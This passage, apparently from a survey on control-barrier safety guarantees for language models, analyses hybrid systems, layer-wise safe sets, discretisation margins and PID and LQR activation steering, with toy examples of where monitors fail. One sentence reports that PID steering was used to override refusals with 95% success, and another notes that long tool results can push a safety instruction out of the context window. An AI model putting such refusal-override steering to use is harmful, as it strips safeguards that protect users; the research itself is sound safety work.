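*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies a barrier condition over this clock, which it keeps separate from the time in which the robot later carries out the plan. Random noise almost always starts outside the safe set, so the method also has to reach the set. According to the paper's first theorem, the ordinary condition dh/dt ≥ −αh ensures that this happens within a finite number of steps. That does not follow, because a process that removes 10% of the violation at every step meets the condition but never reaches the set.

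Another version avoids the problem by moving the boundary. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) develops this idea by adding an allowance to h. The allowance starts large enough for the initial noise to count as safe and shrinks to zero by the last step. If h starts at −2 and the allowance shrinks evenly from 2, h must be at least −1 halfway through and at least 0 at the end. A state that always stays within the allowance therefore finishes in the safe set.

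The software draws each step's noise before choosing the correction, so the discrete-time theorem of Gadginmath and colleagues holds for every possible draw. In practice, the software solves a linear approximation of the condition, and they do not bound the accumulated error. They observed no violations in the final samples of their experiments.

ODESteer could use a shrinking allowance too, since T is known in advance. The speed of the edit would have to vary, because an edit that always moves at speed one may raise h too slowly where h is nearly flat. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) takes a similar approach for physical systems that start in an unsafe state. *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when such systems can reach the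 safe set under limits on the control.

ODESteer could not reproduce the link between the last state and the output. Gadginmath and colleagues stress that their guarantee is exact only when h is defined on the same space in which the sampler moves, such as the pixels of an image. Many image generators work on a compressed version that a decoder later turns into pixels, and then the guarantee holds only up to the decoder's error. In Llama, 18 more layers and a random draw lie between the edited activation and the next token.

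## Two clocks at once: generation as a hybrid system

In real generation, the depth clock runs inside the token clock. The depth barrier of Silvestre and colleagues covers one pass and has to start again after each token. The text filter of Miyaoka and Inoue covers every token but treats each pass as a single step. Control theorists have barrier theorems for hybrid systems, which are processes that evolve for a while, change suddenly and then continue.

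### Flow rules and jump rules

Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, define a hybrid system by four things:

- the flow set C, which contains the states where the system may evolve continuously
- the flow rule F, which gives the rate of change there, dx/dt = F(x)
- the jump set D, which contains the states where the system may jump
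- the jump rule G, which gives the state after a jump, x(next) = G(x)

Time has two parts, (t, j), where t is the total amount of flow so far and j is the number of jumps.

One of their examples is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature z together with the heater setting q, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. Suppose dz/dt = 10 − z with the heater off and 30 − z with it on, so the room would settle at 10 or 30 degrees if the heater never switched. The heater switches on when z falls to 18 and off when z rises to 22. Between switches the system flows, meaning that z changes continuously while q stays constant. Each switch is a jump, which changes only q.

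The safe set is 18 ≤ z ≤ 22. Switching between the two heater settings keeps the room in this range. Neither setting would do so by itself, since one leads to 10 degrees and the other to 30.

### One condition for the flow and one for the jumps

A hybrid system can leave its safe set in two ways, by flowing across the boundary or by jumping over it. The main theorem of Maghenem and Sanfelice has a condition for each. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used here, so with h ≥ 0 for safe states it reads:

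1. Flow: at states of the flow set just outside the safe set, dh/dt ≥ 0.
2. Jump: every jump from a safe state lands on a state with h ≥ 0, and that state lies in the flow set or the jump set.

The flow condition applies just outside the safe set because a system that leaves by flowing must pass from h = 0 to negative values, so h must decrease somewhere just outside the set. The condition forbids this. The thermostat can flow just above 22 degrees only with the heater off, so the temperature falls. Just below 18 degrees, it can flow only with the heater on, so the temperature rises. The jumps don't change z, so both conditions hold.

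Checking only the boundary can fail even when the gradient of h is not zero there. In an example from the same paper, a state x₂ changes at the rate √|x₂| and is safe at or below zero. The rate is zero at the boundary, so a boundary check passes. But a state that starts at zero can either stay there or follow x₂ = t²/4 out of the safe set, because the flow rule is not regular enough to guarantee a single solution. The theorem's condition also covers points just outside the set, where x₂ is rising, so it correctly fails.

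Prajna and Jadbabaie had given a similar theorem in 2004, with a separate function h for each mode of the system. A mode is a setting such as "heater on", which they call a location. During flow, the function of the current mode must not become negative, and a jump from a safe state must land where the new mode's function is zero or positive. Their basic version checks the flow only at the boundary, which leaves the gap described earlier for continuous systems. A stricter version checks it throughout each mode and requires

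h(after the jump) ≥ σ · h(before the jump)

for a fixed σ ≥ 0. With σ between 0 and 1 this is the stepwise barrier condition again, with σ in place of 1 − γ. If the jumps are random, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set instead.

These theorems don't guarantee that the system keeps running. Maghenem and Sanfelice call a set forward pre-invariant if no solution leaves it, even if some solutions end. Forward invariance also requires that every solution be able to continue forever. The text filter that got stuck after "abc" met only the weaker condition, since it never wrote an unacceptable text but also never wrote another token. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa et al., 2026) adds conditions under which solutions exist and continue, so that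 the guarantee is not empty. For a chatbot, pre-invariance is usually the right notion because a reply is supposed to end.

### Fitting a transformer into the definition

The natural mapping takes the text, the layer number and the activations as the state. While the layer number is below L, the activations flow through the layers and the text stays constant, as the heater setting does. When the layer number reaches L, the system jumps: the software picks a token, appends it, sets the layer number back to zero and starts again from the embeddings. (In practice it computes only the newest column and takes the rest from the key-value cache.)

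The jumps fit well because they are real, the software carries them out exactly, and they come once every L layers. The mode-by-mode version of the theorem also suits a model whose safe activations depend on the text, because each text can be a mode with its own function. Prajna and Jadbabaie require finitely many modes, and a finite context window can hold only finitely many texts, although the smallest GPT-2 would need about 10^4814 functions.

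The hybrid system can also handle layers with different weights. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which studies the motion of hidden vectors in reasoning models, points out that these differences make the map change from layer to layer. The layer number is part of the state here, so the flow rule can depend on it. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) instead lets both rules depend directly on the hybrid time (t, j).

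Treating the layers as a continuous flow is artificial. Unlike a temperature, which passes through every value between 18 and 22, an activation has no values between layer 7 and layer 8. A condition on dh/dt just outside the safe set therefore doesn't rule out a step that lands far outside it. It is more accurate to treat every layer as a jump too and leave the flow set empty, which the definition allows. Only the jump condition then remains, and it has to hold at every safe state of every layer. The result is an ordinary stepwise system with two kinds of step. The hybrid description still helps to organise the proof, because it allows a different safe set at each layer and for each text, but the proof doesn't use the theorem's condition on continuous flow.

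The growing text is easier to handle. One can keep the state at a fixed dimension by reserving room for a full context window from the start and filling the unused positions with zeros.

Some authors use "hybrid" more loosely. *Semantic Lenia* (2026) calls a language model a hybrid dynamical system because it produces discrete tokens from continuous vectors. Its state is one hidden vector, with 4,096 components for Llama-3.1-8B, and its time advances in whole tokens. The state doesn't evolve continuously between tokens, so in control theory this is a discrete-time system with a real-valued state.

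### Pakniyat's three indices

Pakniyat's October 2026 paper is the most careful attempt so far to separate a language model's clocks. It uses three indices that advance at very different rates. The layer index advances as fast as the hardware can compute each layer. The token index advances at nearly regular intervals, since each token needs a full pass. The third index counts switches between two modes, and nobody knows in advance at which token the next switch will happen.

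The model writes text in the generation mode. When it writes a tool call, the text enters a set that Pakniyat calls a switching manifold, and the system changes to the tool mode. Generation stops while a program, a database or a robot carries out the call. A jump map then adds the encoded result to the text, and the model resumes writing.

The jumps in this hybrid system are tool calls, and tokens are ordinary steps between them. Only something outside the model might change continuously, such as a robot arm that moves while text generation is paused.

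The mathematical results concern the generation mode. Pakniyat shows that the Markov chain of windows has at least one stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible windows that stays the same after another token is generated. Greedy decoding falls into a loop, and the number of steps before the loop and the loop's length are each at most the number of possible windows. The paper doesn't mention that this allows a safety check. If the safety rule depends only on the window, anyone can verify an endless greedy reply to one prompt by running the model until a window repeats and checking each window, although the bound is far too large to guarantee that this finishes in practice.

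A tool call can invalidate both results unless the state also includes the outside world. The same command may return different output tomorrow, so the text alone no longer determines the probabilities for the next text.

Pakniyat also models errors in replies that make a series of checkable claims. Suppose that after any run of correct claims, the next one is wrong with probability at least α. Then the probability that the first M claims are all correct is at most (1 − α)^M. With α = 1%, a hundred claims are all correct at most 37% of the time. A second result assumes instead that the error is expected to grow by at least a fixed amount from each claim to the next, and adds up those amounts. Both results give upper limits on the model's reliability, whereas a safety guarantee needs an upper limit on how often it fails. The assumptions don't follow from the architecture, and Pakniyat leaves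 measuring α for real models to future work.

The paper contains no barrier theorem and leaves a detailed hybrid treatment of agents that use tools to future work. For now, the model is a set of definitions that others could build on.

### Four axes in "Controllable AI"

Amo Alonso and Pavone, writing a month later, use four nested axes. Each step on one axis requires the system to run every axis inside it to completion. Their "token axis" runs over the positions within one layer, so it differs from the token clock despite the similar name. Along this axis, they describe attention as a small dynamical system that carries each token's key forward until a later query uses it.

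| What advances | Pakniyat | Amo Alonso and Pavone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position within a layer | no separate index | token axis |
| Layer (depth clock) | layer index | depth axis |
| Generated token (token clock) | token index | generation axis |
| Tool call | mode-switch index | interaction axis |
| User turn (turn clock) | no separate index | interaction axis |

All four axes advance in discrete steps, which avoids the forced flow. This framework lacks Pakniyat's separate tool mode, which has its own rules. Conversations and tool calls both update the context through the same interaction rule, which Amo Alonso and Pavone treat as unknown.

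Every controller in their article works on one axis without accounting for the others, but a correction on a slow axis changes the conditions for every faster loop inside it. They acknowledge this gap, the one that matters most for a barrier. They suggest cascaded control, the standard engineering method for nested loops, and note that nobody has yet applied it here.

### Four links between a safe text and the next one

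For greedy decoding it is possible to write down exactly what a proof across both clocks needs. For each text s and each layer ℓ from 0 to L, choose a set A(ℓ, s) of activations that count as safe. Also choose a set V(s) of allowed next tokens. The proof has four links:

1. Start: if s is safe, its embeddings lie in A(0, s).
2. Layers: each layer maps A(ℓ−1, s) into A(ℓ, s).
3. Choice: every final activation in A(L, s) gives its highest score to a token in V(s).
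4. Text: adding any token in V(s) to a safe text s gives another safe text.

If the text so far is safe, link 1 puts the forward pass in a safe state, and link 2, applied L times, keeps it there. Links 3 and 4 then ensure that the model picks an allowed token and that the longer text is safe. The same argument applies to the next token. In hybrid-systems terms, link 2 is the flow condition, and the other links together form the jump condition.

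Conversely, if greedy decoding never leaves the safe texts, all four links hold when A(ℓ, s) contains only the activation the model produces at layer ℓ and V(s) contains only the token it picks. But checking the links for these sets means running the model on every safe text, so the intermediate sets save work only if one simple set covers many texts. They are also useful when something edits the activations, because their width shows how large an edit the proof allows.

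The allowed region in Link 3 has an inconvenient shape for barrier methods, which work most easily with one smooth function. The model picks a token when its score is higher than every other token's. With 50,257 tokens, this condition amounts to 50,256 linear inequalities on the final vector after the last normalisation. The allowed region is the union of the regions defined this way for each allowed token, and it may be disconnected.

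A token veto like Miyaoka and Inoue's enforces links 3 and 4, and Silvestre and colleagues aim to prove link 2. The learned set in BarrierSteer is a candidate for only one of the sets, A(20, s), and is the same for every text.

### A model with two layers and three tokens

A very small transformer illustrates all four links. Its vocabulary is a, b and c, its window holds two tokens, and each token's vector is a single number, −1 for a and 1 for b. A text is safe if it contains no c and never has two b's in a row. The number for c doesn't matter, since no safe text contains c. Prompts have at least two tokens.

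Layer 1 is attention with equal weights. It adds the average of the two numbers in the window to the newest one. Layer 2 is a feed-forward network that adds −1.5 times its input, so it turns x into −0.5x. The final scores are 0 for a, x for b and 2x − 2 for c. The model therefore picks a if x is at most 0, b if x is above 0 and at most 2, and c if x is above 2. (Ties go to the earlier letter.)

Working backwards from the allowed tokens gives the safe sets:

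| Text ends in | Allowed next | Safe after layer 2 | Safe after layer 1 | Safe at the start | Actual start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | a or b | x ≤ 2 | x ≥ −4 | x ≥ −7/3 | −1 |
| b | a | x ≤ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 1/3 | 1 |

For example, after a "b" the final number must be at most 0. Layer 2 multiplies by −0.5, so the number before it must be at least 0. Layer 1 turns a starting number x into 1.5x − 0.5 when the older token is an "a", so x must be at least 1/3. The actual starting number is 1, and all four links hold. Six inequalities cover safe texts of every length. Starting from "aa", the model writes "aababab...", which repeats in a loop of two tokens.

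The safe side of the boundary changes from one layer to the next. After a b, the function that suits the last layer is h = −x, which is −1 at the start, −1 after layer 1, and 0.5 at the end. A barrier with one function for the whole pass, like the one Silvestre and colleagues use, would reject this pass even though it is safe.

Two changes to layer 2 show what a proof on one clock can miss. In the first, layer 2 adds −3.5 times its input, turning x into −2.5x, and in the second it adds −0.5 times its input, turning x into 0.5x. Each entry below gives the final number and the token it selects.

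| Last two tokens | After layer 1 | Original | First change | Second change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aa | −2 | 1, b | 5, **c** | −1, a |
| ba | −1 | 0.5, b | 2.5, **c** | −0.5, a |
| ab | 1 | −0.5, a | −2.5, a | 0.5, **b** |

(Bold tokens make the text unsafe.)

With the first change, a check on the token clock can still pass. Every safe text has a safe next token, because a is always allowed, so the problem can't be detected from the text alone. A monitor that reads the vector after layer 1 once per token would also record the same numbers as in the original model. But link 2 fails, because layer 2 now carries the number too far and the model writes c after "aa".

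The layer-by-layer controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe would miss this too. It reads a feature from the activations and, if the reading is outside a chosen band, makes the smallest edit that brings it back. If the feature is x itself and the band is −2 to 2, the controller does nothing, because x is −1 before layer 1 and −2 before layer 2. The pass then ends at 5. In their equations each correction comes before a layer, so there is none after the last layer. A correction there would bring x down from 5 to 2, and the model would pick b.

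With the second change, a check on the depth clock can succeed even though the text becomes unsafe. Suppose we use h = 2 − x to keep the model from choosing c. In every pass that begins from a safe text, x is never above 1, so h is at least 1 at every layer. This correctly proves that the model never chooses c from a safe text. But after "ab" it picks b, and "abb" is unsafe. One function for all texts cannot express a rule about two tokens in a row. A function that depends on the text would require x ≤ 0 after a b, but the pass after "ab" starts at x = 1, outside that set, so a theorem about passes that start inside the set gives no guarantee.

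This model is small enough that anyone could run all three windows and find both faults. A full check on the token clock misses nothing if it includes what the layers do with each text. Such a check is infeasible for a real model, which is why people study one clock at a time.

The intervals also show how large an edit can safely be. In the original model, the number after layer 1 is 1 when the text ends in b, and it must stay at or above 0. A steering method that subtracts 0.8 from it for some unrelated purpose is harmless, but subtracting 1.2 leaves −0.2, which makes the final number 0.1, and the model writes a second b.

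### Tool calls as a change of mode

Tools add a third kind of step. The mode-by-mode theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie suits them because safety means something different in each mode. h can be a function of the text while the model writes, but while a tool runs it has to describe the outside world, such as the money left in an account or the distance between a robot and a person. A harmless-looking command can do damage there that later text can't undo.

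A proof that includes tools must also show three things: the state in which the tool starts is safe by the tool mode's standard, the tool keeps the world safe while it runs, and the text is safe once the result is added. The theorem requires every possible outcome of a jump to be safe, so the proof needs some bound on what a tool can return.

A long result can also push earlier tokens out of the window, which in Pakniyat's model keeps only the most recent ones. With GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, a result of 1,000 tokens leaves room for only the 24 tokens before it. If the prompt began with a safety instruction, one such jump removes it. Current models have far longer windows, but web pages and log files can be long too. A proof that relies on a safety instruction has to show that the instruction is still in the window after the jump.

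Hybrid safety filters act on both continuous change and jumps. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a filter that checks a planned jump and allows it if it is safe. After the jump, the filter monitors the continuous control and adjusts it only at the edge of the safe set. For an agent, this would mean checking a command before it runs and then supervising the tool while it works. The filters of Jirwankar and colleagues can use different controls for continuous motion and for jumps. In their example of a pendulum that hits a wall, the controller applies a force during the swing and sets how strongly the pendulum rebounds at impact. In a language model, the equivalent would be editing the activations during a pass and vetoing the token at the end of it.

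Some newer agents would need a further mode. The agents in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) switch between a text mode, from which they call tools, and a latent mode, in which they generate continuous vectors instead of tokens. The latent mode produces no tokens to veto or text to classify, so links 3 and 4 cannot be applied during it. A certificate would have to show that each step from one vector to the next preserves safety until the agent writes text again.

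## Whether a continuous-time guarantee survives a finite number of layers

Silvestre and colleagues prove their depth barrier for a differential equation, but a real model has a few dozen separate layers, each with its own weights. The argument for carrying the theorem over is that Euler steps approximate the equation, but at the barrier's boundary even a tiny approximation error in the wrong direction puts the state outside.

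### A rotation that leaves the safe set

Let the state be a point in the plane and the safe set a disc of radius 1, so that h(x, y) = 1 − x² − y². Suppose the differential equation rotates the point by half a turn around the centre during one pass. Its distance from the centre never changes, so a point that starts on the unit circle stays on it. For the same reason, dh/dt is zero everywhere and the barrier condition holds for every α.

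In a 32-layer network built from the same equation, each layer moves the point along the tangent by π/32 ≈ 0.098 times its radius. Because the step is straight, it always ends slightly further out. Each layer multiplies the radius by √(1 + 0.098²) ≈ 1.0048, so a point that starts on the circle ends at a radius of about 1.17. With 320 layers and steps a tenth as long, it ends at about 1.016. More layers reduce the error, but no finite number keeps the point in the disc.

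The continuous-time guarantee holds for any positive α, but with a step size of one, α can be at most 1, like γ in the stepwise condition.

### The margin that closes the gap

The fix is to expand h over one step. Let F be the update that a layer adds to x, and let M be a bound on how sharply h can curve downwards along the step. Then

h(x + F) ≥ h(x) + ∇h(x)·F − ½M‖F‖².

The term ∇h(x)·F is the rate dh/dt from the continuous theorem. If the layers satisfy

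∇h(x)·F ≥ −γh(x) + ½M‖F‖², with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

then h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), which is the stepwise barrier condition. The finite step therefore costs a margin of half the curvature times the squared size of the update.

For the disc, M is 2 and ‖F‖² is 0.0096 at the boundary. The condition therefore requires h to rise at a rate of at least 0.0096 there, but under the rotation its rate is zero. A controller that also pulled the point inward by about 0.005 per layer would keep it in the disc. If a network had twice as many layers with updates half as large, the margin would be a quarter as large in each layer and half as large in total.

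If h is linear, M is zero and no margin is needed. This applies to older steering methods such as CAA and ITI, but not to the nonlinear functions in BarrierSteer and ODESteer. For the depth barrier, M would have to account for h₁, which includes the layer's update, so it would also depend on the curvature of attention and the feed-forward network.

As with BarrierSteer, the software can check a finished step by evaluating h. The margin helps the controller choose a correction u, because it replaces a complicated function of u with a simple bound. If the controller adds u after the layer has run, the expansion can start from the layer's output, and the margin is then ½M‖u‖². A small correction therefore needs only a small margin, however large the layer's own update was.

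### What sampled-data barriers can and cannot lend

The margin above has the same form as the one that Breeden and colleagues derive for a computer that controls a machine but updates its input only once every T units of time. They also measure how much safe space a margin wastes, since the tightened condition can keep the system out of a strip just inside the boundary. For a simulated robot that drives around an obstacle of radius 10, the strip has these widths, measured by h:

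| T | Older exponential bound | Margin proportional to T | Margin from the second derivative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10^42 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

The older bound grows exponentially with T, at a rate set by constants that describe how fast the dynamics can change, so it is useless at the longest interval. With the second-derivative margin, cutting the interval to a tenth shrinks the strip to a hundredth of its width. In another simulation, the robot got through a corridor 0.3 units wide with this margin but stopped with the best of the other methods.

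An engineer can use a faster computer to shorten T and narrow the strip, but T is always 1 in a trained transformer. The fixed T also affects whether a suitable control exists. Suppose some permitted input can beat the ordinary barrier condition by at least m at every safe state. Breeden and colleagues prove that the tightened condition can then always be met if T is small enough, and one of their limits on T is 2m divided by the largest second derivative of h along the motion. With T fixed at 1, the controller must be strong enough for m to be at least half that second derivative.

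Taylor and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that they call practical safety. For any distance, however small, there is a step size below which the state stays within that distance of the safe set. They check this only at the sampling instants, because margins that also cover the time in between are often very conservative. A transformer loses nothing by this, since nothing happens between layers, but the guarantee again depends on being able to shrink the step.

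Both papers study systems governed by a differential equation, where the steps come from the controller or from an approximate model. A transformer actually computes in layers, and the differential equation is an approximation of them. A stepwise barrier condition that holds for the layers is therefore exact, and sampled-data theory is needed only if the analysis starts from the equation.

### Evidence on whether trained layers follow a smooth flow

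The margin would be small if trained layers took short steps, and the differential equation would be a good guide if those steps changed gradually with depth. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied residual networks with L layers and steps of length 1/L. They proved that the network's state differs from the solution of the equation by at most

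C(e^K − 1)/(2KL),

where K measures how strongly the rate of change depends on the state, and C bounds the acceleration along the path. For the rotation with 32 layers the bound is 1.09, while the actual gap is 0.17.

The gap need not vanish as networks get deeper, despite the factor 1/L, because C can grow with L if neighbouring layers differ. In one of their examples, each layer adds θ²/L to the state, and the weight θ alternates between 1 and −1, so the network adds 1 in total. If a differential equation instead moves the weight smoothly between 1 and −1, the weight passes through zero each time and the equation adds only 1/3, which leaves a gap of 2/3 at any depth.

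The same network also fits the equation we get by interpolating the layers' updates instead of their weights. In that equation, the update is constant and adds exactly 1. A network therefore doesn't determine a unique differential equation, and a barrier proof for one such equation may be about motion that the network never makes.

Sander and colleagues show that in networks with linear layers, training keeps the weights of neighbouring layers close together if they start close and the initial loss is small. A smooth flow would also allow earlier states to be reconstructed from later ones, which would save memory during training, but this failed when they tried it on ResNet-101, an ordinary image-recognition network.

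#### Similar states and dissimilar updates

Neighbouring layers in trained language models hold very similar vectors, but this is weak evidence of smooth flow. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show that most of the similarity arises because the residual stream is a running sum. They combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, which is roughly the count of distinguishable states in a pass. Even if every layer's update were unrelated to the others, this number would be only 2L/(L+1) for L layers, or 1.94 for 32 layers.

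Fifteen of the sixteen models they measured scored lower still, by 20% to 44%, largely because their updates are correlated. This is some evidence for a flow, but their similarity measure ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale. The rotation above would score as perfectly similar at every layer, even if it happened in two enormous steps and the point left the safe set.

The updates give mixed evidence about smoothness. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports that updates in a trained 48-layer model have low similarity overall and align only between nearby layers. A smooth but winding path would produce the same pattern. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the weight matrices of neighbouring layers resemble each other, but only on the side that reads from or writes to the residual stream. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds that the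 directions in which adjacent blocks act most strongly are largely unrelated. This is consistent with each block making its own addition to a shared store, but it does not test smoothness directly.

Step sizes vary across layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the size of each update in Llama 3.1 70B relative to the norm of the residual stream. This ratio is steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few. Since the margin grows with the square of the update, the margin may be largest just before the model chooses a token.

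The same paper has the best evidence for a flow. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that deeper models spread the same computation over more, smaller steps, much as Euler's method does with a smaller step size.

A barrier condition has to hold for individual hidden vectors, and an average of those vectors can look much smoother than the vectors themselves. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) averaged the hidden vectors of Pythia-160M over all the places where a given token comes next, then approximated each layer's effect on these averages with an affine map (a matrix plus a constant offset). Only about 3% of the step is non-affine for the averages, compared with a median of 17% for individual vectors. Quemy also fitted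 a separate map for every layer, so even a perfect fit would not show that one layer resembles the next.

#### Models built or trained as differential equations

A transformer can be designed to be smooth in depth. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to generate all the weights as functions of a continuous layer index. The resulting models perform about as well as ordinary GPT-style ones. Practical safety in the sense of Taylor and colleagues is possible in principle for these models, because users can reduce the solver's step size after training.

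The learned weights still change a lot with depth. Their eigenvalues grow towards the output, and in a simulation with weights that grow similarly, the tokens did not form the clusters predicted by theories with constant weights. In an earlier design, the *N-ODE Transformer* (2020), the solver picks its own steps to keep the estimated error below a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. That model was only an encoder, which reads a whole text at once. In a model that writes token by token, each token's solver would stop at different depths, and attention would have to interpolate between them.

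Training methods provide an indirect test for ordinary transformers. In *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026) run the layers at the same time on several processors. A coarse solution, which takes one long step in place of, say, four layers, links the separately computed layers, and repeated corrections improve it. This works early in training, but later the approximate gradients make training diverge or stall, and the software must return to running the layers in order. For a 128-layer BERT model, the warning signal for this problem appeared after about 70,000 batches.

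Lauga and colleagues similarly used their coarse models for only 35 of 16,000 training steps, because the benefit faded. These failures show that a coarse solution good enough for early training is not good enough later. They don't prove that the layers become less smooth, because part of the reason may be that training needs more precise gradients as it converges. A barrier proof needs a more accurate solution than either stage of training. In the GPT test, Jiang and colleagues also put only the middle 16 of 20 layers in the differential-equation form.

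### A separate safe set for each layer

The alternative is to drop the differential equation and use the second of the four links in the previous section, in which each layer ℓ has its own safe set A(ℓ). The layers can have unrelated weights and make large updates. The guarantee holds only through layer L, but that is the last layer of the pass.

The rotation is easy to handle with a sequence of safe sets. Let A(32) be the disc of radius 1, and make each earlier disc about half a percent smaller than the next, so that the first has a radius of 0.86. Any point that starts in the first disc ends within radius 1, without a controller or a margin. This works because the discs grow enough to allow for the outward drift, all of which would have to be stopped if the safe set were fixed.

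A real layer is hard to check. Testing even two values for each of the 4,096 components of one Llama-3 vector would take 2^4096 ≈ 10^1233 points. Verification software instead passes a simple shape through the layer and encloses the result in another simple shape, which overestimates the result slightly each time. If we use upright squares for the rotation, each layer widens the square by a factor of 1.098, so after 32 layers it is 20 times its original width, while the true set has grown by only 17%. Discs would match this set exactly, but nobody knows which shapes suit the layers of a language model. Attention also makes each token's next state depend on all the earlier tokens, so a set for one vector has to allow for every text that could come before it.

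Moving the state into the set after each layer avoids the need for the proof. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe a 2025 method by Cheng and Alonso that projects activations into safe sets learned from data. They object that it corrects each layer independently and that the corrections can be large enough to harm the output. An exact projection puts the state in each set by construction, but whether the learned sets correspond to safe text remains an open question.

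### Controllers that treat layers as steps

Two recent steering methods treat layers as the steps of a control problem. They show what one can prove about a forward pass with finitely many layers, though neither comes with a proof that a safe set is invariant.

#### PID steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, start from the same difference of averages as CAA, written r(k) for layer k, and treat it as an error to remove. Ordinary steering is proportional control, because it pushes in proportion to the present error. They add the other two terms of a PID controller, the standard controller in industry:

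u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The middle term responds to errors that persist over many layers, and the last term damps overshoot.

They derive the method from a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u, t) − x, where f is the steered layer. An Euler step of size one gives x(next) = f, which is the layer again. The equation itself moves differently. If f is constant, the exact solution covers only 63% of the distance to f in one unit of time, while the layer covers all of it. This does no harm, because the proofs use the stepwise error

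e(k+1) = A(k)[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) and w(k) is a disturbance that collects what the linear model leaves out.

Under a constant disturbance w, proportional control leaves a permanent error. For example, with A = 1, K_p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the error settles at 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term removes the part of this error that the control can reach and that, if the gains are small enough, the remaining error stays within a bound set by the size of the disturbance, a property called input-to-state stability. The derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

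These results concern the average error over a set of prompts, so individual prompts can be unsafe even when the average is safe. Removing a permanent error also takes time, and one demonstration uses a randomly initialised model with 150 layers, far more than most language models have. Skifstad and colleagues point out that the method computes its steering vectors in advance, so it doesn't adjust them to the current prompt.

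In the toxicity test, PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama3-8B. The best competing method reached 0.7% on Gemma and 1.2% on Llama. With PID steering, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama. The mathematics works for any target, and Nguyen and colleagues also used the method to override refusals. This attack succeeded 95% of the time on Llama3.1-8B.

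#### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues plan corrections across all the layers and adjust them to the current prompt. They approximate each layer as linear around the average activations of desired examples. A standard method, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), then works backwards from the last layer to find gains that balance the remaining error against the size of the corrections. During generation, they measure how strongly the newest token's vector expresses a feature at each layer and correct it towards a target.

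Recomputing the linear approximations for each prompt would be slow, so the method computes the gains once. This relies on a layer's Jacobians being similar across inputs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Jacobians from unrelated prompts in Gemma-2-2B score about 0.8 in the early and late layers and lower in the middle.

Their main theorem bounds the distance d between the steered state and a reference path. In each layer, the controlled linear dynamics carry the existing error forward, and the linear approximation adds a new error of at most (c/2)d², where c measures the layer's curvature. This has the same form as the barrier margin, with the layer's curvature in place of h's. If the linear part multiplies d by 0.9 and c is 0.1, a distance of 1 shrinks to at most 0.95, but a distance of 3 may grow to 3.15. With these values, the bound shrinks only for states that start within 2 of the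 reference path, and a hostile prompt may start further away.

The bound defines a tube around the reference path, which is close to having a safe set for each layer. If the whole tube were safe, every pass that started in it would be safe. But Skifstad and colleagues estimate c as the largest value seen in sampled runs, and they tested the bound on 10 runs, where it held at every layer. The theorem also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the path, but the steering method corrects only the part along the feature direction, so its tube would need a new calculation.

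The toxicity test ran each of 1,000 prompts five times. In this table, "live feedback" means a PID controller that reads the current activation and has the same target as Activation-LQR.

| Model | No steering | PID steering | PID with live feedback | ODESteer | Activation-LQR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.58% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.70% | 0.12% |
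| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.68% | 0.12% |

Live feedback makes a large difference only on Qwen, where PID steering with precomputed vectors didn't work at all. Planning across layers helps on all three models. On Gemma, the text also became less natural, and its perplexity (how poorly another model predicts the text) rose from 9.0 to 12.3. Steering for truthfulness had a larger side effect. On Qwen2.5-32B, it raised the TruthfulQA score from 55% to 85% but lowered MMLU accuracy from 83% to 75%.

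### Models that loop one block

Some transformers run the same block of layers several times before they choose a token. Depth is then closer to ordinary time, because the same rule updates the state on every pass and the number of passes can vary. A barrier proof is also shorter, because it needs only one check that the block maps a safe set into itself, rather than a separate check for every layer. If that check holds, a state that starts in the set is still in it after any number of passes.

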